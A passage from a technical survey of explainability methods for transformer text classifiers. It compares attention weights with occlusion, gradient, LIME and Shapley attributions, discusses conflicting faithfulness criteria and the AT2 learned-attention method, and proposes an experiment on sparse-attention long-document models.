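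The 2021 paper also tests how much DistilBERT depends on its attention weights. When every position got an equal weight, accuracy on IMDB film reviews was 87.9 per cent, compared with 89.0 for the ordinary model. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 59.9 per cent, compared with 77.9. A transformer can therefore do almost as well on film reviews without giving some positions more weight than others.

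### Occlusion against gradients

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, did test occlusion on transformer classifiers, though without attention in the comparison. They rated each method on five properties:

- agreement with human highlights
- how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence
- faithfulness, measured by masking 0 to 100 per cent of the tokens in order of importance
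- whether models that process a text similarly get similar explanations
- whether texts that a model processes similarly get similar explanations

The table shows the average over the five properties for BERT, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A gradient has one number for each dimension of a token's embedding, and the researchers reduced these to one score per token by taking either the gradient's length or the mean of its numbers.

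| Importance score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Gradient, length | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |

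Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are best overall and occlusion-based methods worst. But the choice between length and mean matters more than most choices between methods. Random scores beat occlusion on film reviews, so the average does not measure faithfulness alone.

Gradients also did better on the faithfulness property, which is surprising because that test removes text and should favour occlusion. This may partly be because occlusion and the test removed text differently. Occlusion replaced each token with zeros, while the test used mask tokens, and Hase and colleagues later found zero vectors to be a much worse replacement for BERT on film reviews. The test also masks many tokens together, whereas occlusion hides one at a time and misses repeated evidence. The film reviews average 835 tokens, so the same evidence can easily appear more than once.

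The result is therefore a reason for caution about single-token occlusion with zeros. It is weaker evidence about methods that hide many blocks at once with mask tokens, such as MSP. LIME also hides many words at once, and it did far better than occlusion on two of the three datasets.

### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Even with one model and one text, two reasonable tests can prefer opposite explanations. In the film review example, "dull" had the better comprehensiveness and "not dull" the better sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion, infidelity. Infidelity measures how well the scores $\phi$ predict the change in the output $s$ when a random change $I$ is made to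 the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big] .$$

Lower is better. When the change is a removal, $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of the removed tokens' scores.

The choice of removals can reverse the ranking within this one criterion. For the classifier that needs only one of the two mentions of pneumonia, leave-one-out gives each mention a score of 0, and the Shapley value of each is 0.5. If the evaluator removes one mention at a time, leave-one-out predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while the infidelity of the Shapley values is 0.25. If the evaluator always removes both, the infidelity is 1 for leave-one-out and 0 for the Shapley values.

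Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices that the word "faithful" leaves open: how to interpret the explanation as a claim, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine their results. They argue that the justification for these choices has to come from the setting where the explanation is used. Their case study is the notice American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, listing the principal reasons for the refusal.

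People can therefore choose a removal test that fits their question. A patient might ask about one sentence in a hospital note, while an auditor might ask about all the gender words in a biography.

Choosing a test for an attention highlight is harder, because we can't tell from a weight what any particular removal will do. The reader has to decide what the highlight means. If it means that the prediction depended on the highlighted words, a removal test is appropriate. A defender can make the narrower claim that the head gave this position this share of its attention, which is true but doesn't answer the patient's or the auditor's question.

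### Attention as an estimate of removal

The best case for attention treats the weights as raw data. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) ask whether the attention weights from a model's many heads can be combined to predict the effect of removing parts of the input. They study generative language models, and the task is to find which parts of the input led to a given response.

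Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$. The score of a piece of text $i$ is

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i) ,$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients, the researchers take 2,000 examples and make 32 altered versions of each. Every version hides each piece with a probability of one half, by closing the attention mask over it. They then adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible pieces correlate as well as possible with the log odds of the original response.

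In one example from the AT2 paper, the model has to find the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One attention head puts large weights on the distances of the three field goals, while others attend to seemingly unrelated text. Averaging over all heads gives the highest score to an arbitrary token. AT2 learns to rely on heads like the first and ignore the rest.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using four summarisation and question-answering datasets. They measured how far the probability of the response fell when they removed the five highest-scoring pieces, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. On both measures, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which takes at least 32 runs for each one. Plain averaging did quite badly for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients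 learned on a general dataset worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

Training takes about 64,000 model runs. After that, an explanation takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 explanations, the method has used less total compute than one that needs 32 runs per example. If it worked equally well for a long-document classifier, where MSP needs 1,000 runs per document, it would use less than MSP after about 64 explanations.

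AT2 is both trained and tested on removal, so the circularity remains. But it has to predict the effects of removal on texts it was not trained on, and it could have failed. Its success shows that attention weights contain information about what the output depends on. AT2 also inherits the faults of removal as a standard, so if a model responds strangely to masked attention, AT2 learns to predict that strange response.

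*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. It uses one attention average per head, which gives 1,152 numbers for each image region in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. Its training examples include only cases where the model's final answer was correct, so the estimates may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

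#### A classifier built for sentence weights

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* gives attention a different advantage through the design of the classifier. The model predicts which statutes apply to the facts of a legal case, choosing among 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code or ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. It encodes each sentence separately as a vector. Each statute has its own attention heads, whose queries come from the statute's text, and its own classifier, which takes the heads' weighted averages of the sentence vectors as input. The explanation is the sentence with the highest weight in each head. For the section on cruelty to a wife, the model picked out a sentence about a husband who harassed his wife over her dowry.

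This design avoids several of the problems with attention in BERT or Longformer. Sentences don't mix before the model weighs them, so each weight belongs to one sentence. No residual path carries other text around the weights, and each statute has its own highlight. Each sentence vector has 768 numbers, so by Brunner and colleagues' formula, the weights are guaranteed some freedom to vary without changing a head's output only if a case has at least 770 sentences.

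A high weight doesn't show which way a sentence pushed the prediction, because that depends on the later layers, so the researchers' check of deleting the top-weighted sentences is still necessary. The model ignores sentence order and encodes each sentence alone, so deleting one doesn't change the others' encodings. This makes the check easier to interpret than it would be in a Longformer.

Both studies treat removal as the standard and attention as an estimate that takes less computation. They therefore accept the critics' point that attention weights need outside confirmation before anyone treats them as explanations. They also support the defenders' view that the weights can be informative enough to replace most of the removals, provided someone has learned which heads to trust or built the model so that the weights have a clear meaning. Neither result supports the usual practice of highlighting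 input by averaging attention across the heads of an ordinary transformer.

### The missing comparison on sparse patterns

None of these studies compares attention with occlusion on a Longformer or BigBird classifier. Bujel and colleagues tested Longformer's attention against human highlights, and the clinicians' review compared MSP with another removal method on BigBird. A direct comparison would require scoring the same blocks of the same documents with both attention and occlusion.

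The classifier should first train on texts with varying shares of masked tokens, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. The attention scores should include the classification token's last-layer weights, rollout, and a learned combination of heads in the style of AT2. The removal scores should include leave-one-out and MSP, with gradients and random scores for reference. The same set of random removals could be used to compute the MSP scores and train the head combination, but the evaluation would use other documents and a different replacement rule. For example, if the explanations were computed by replacing tokens with masks, the evaluation could delete whole sentences.

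The documents should also contain some evidence whose importance is known. Bastings and colleagues (2021) planted artificial clues in real texts and checked whether importance measures found them. Madsen and colleagues, who describe this work, consider it the most valid of the earlier tests, although a model may behave differently on texts with planted clues. In long documents, the experimenter could vary how far apart two clues are and how often each is repeated. This would show whether attention weights miss evidence that travels through many windows, and whether leave-one-out misses evidence that appears twice.

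Finally, a full-attention model should process the same documents, to separate the effect of the sparse pattern from the effect of length. At 50 milliseconds per run, 1,000 runs on each of 500 documents would take about seven hours for each model, plus training time.
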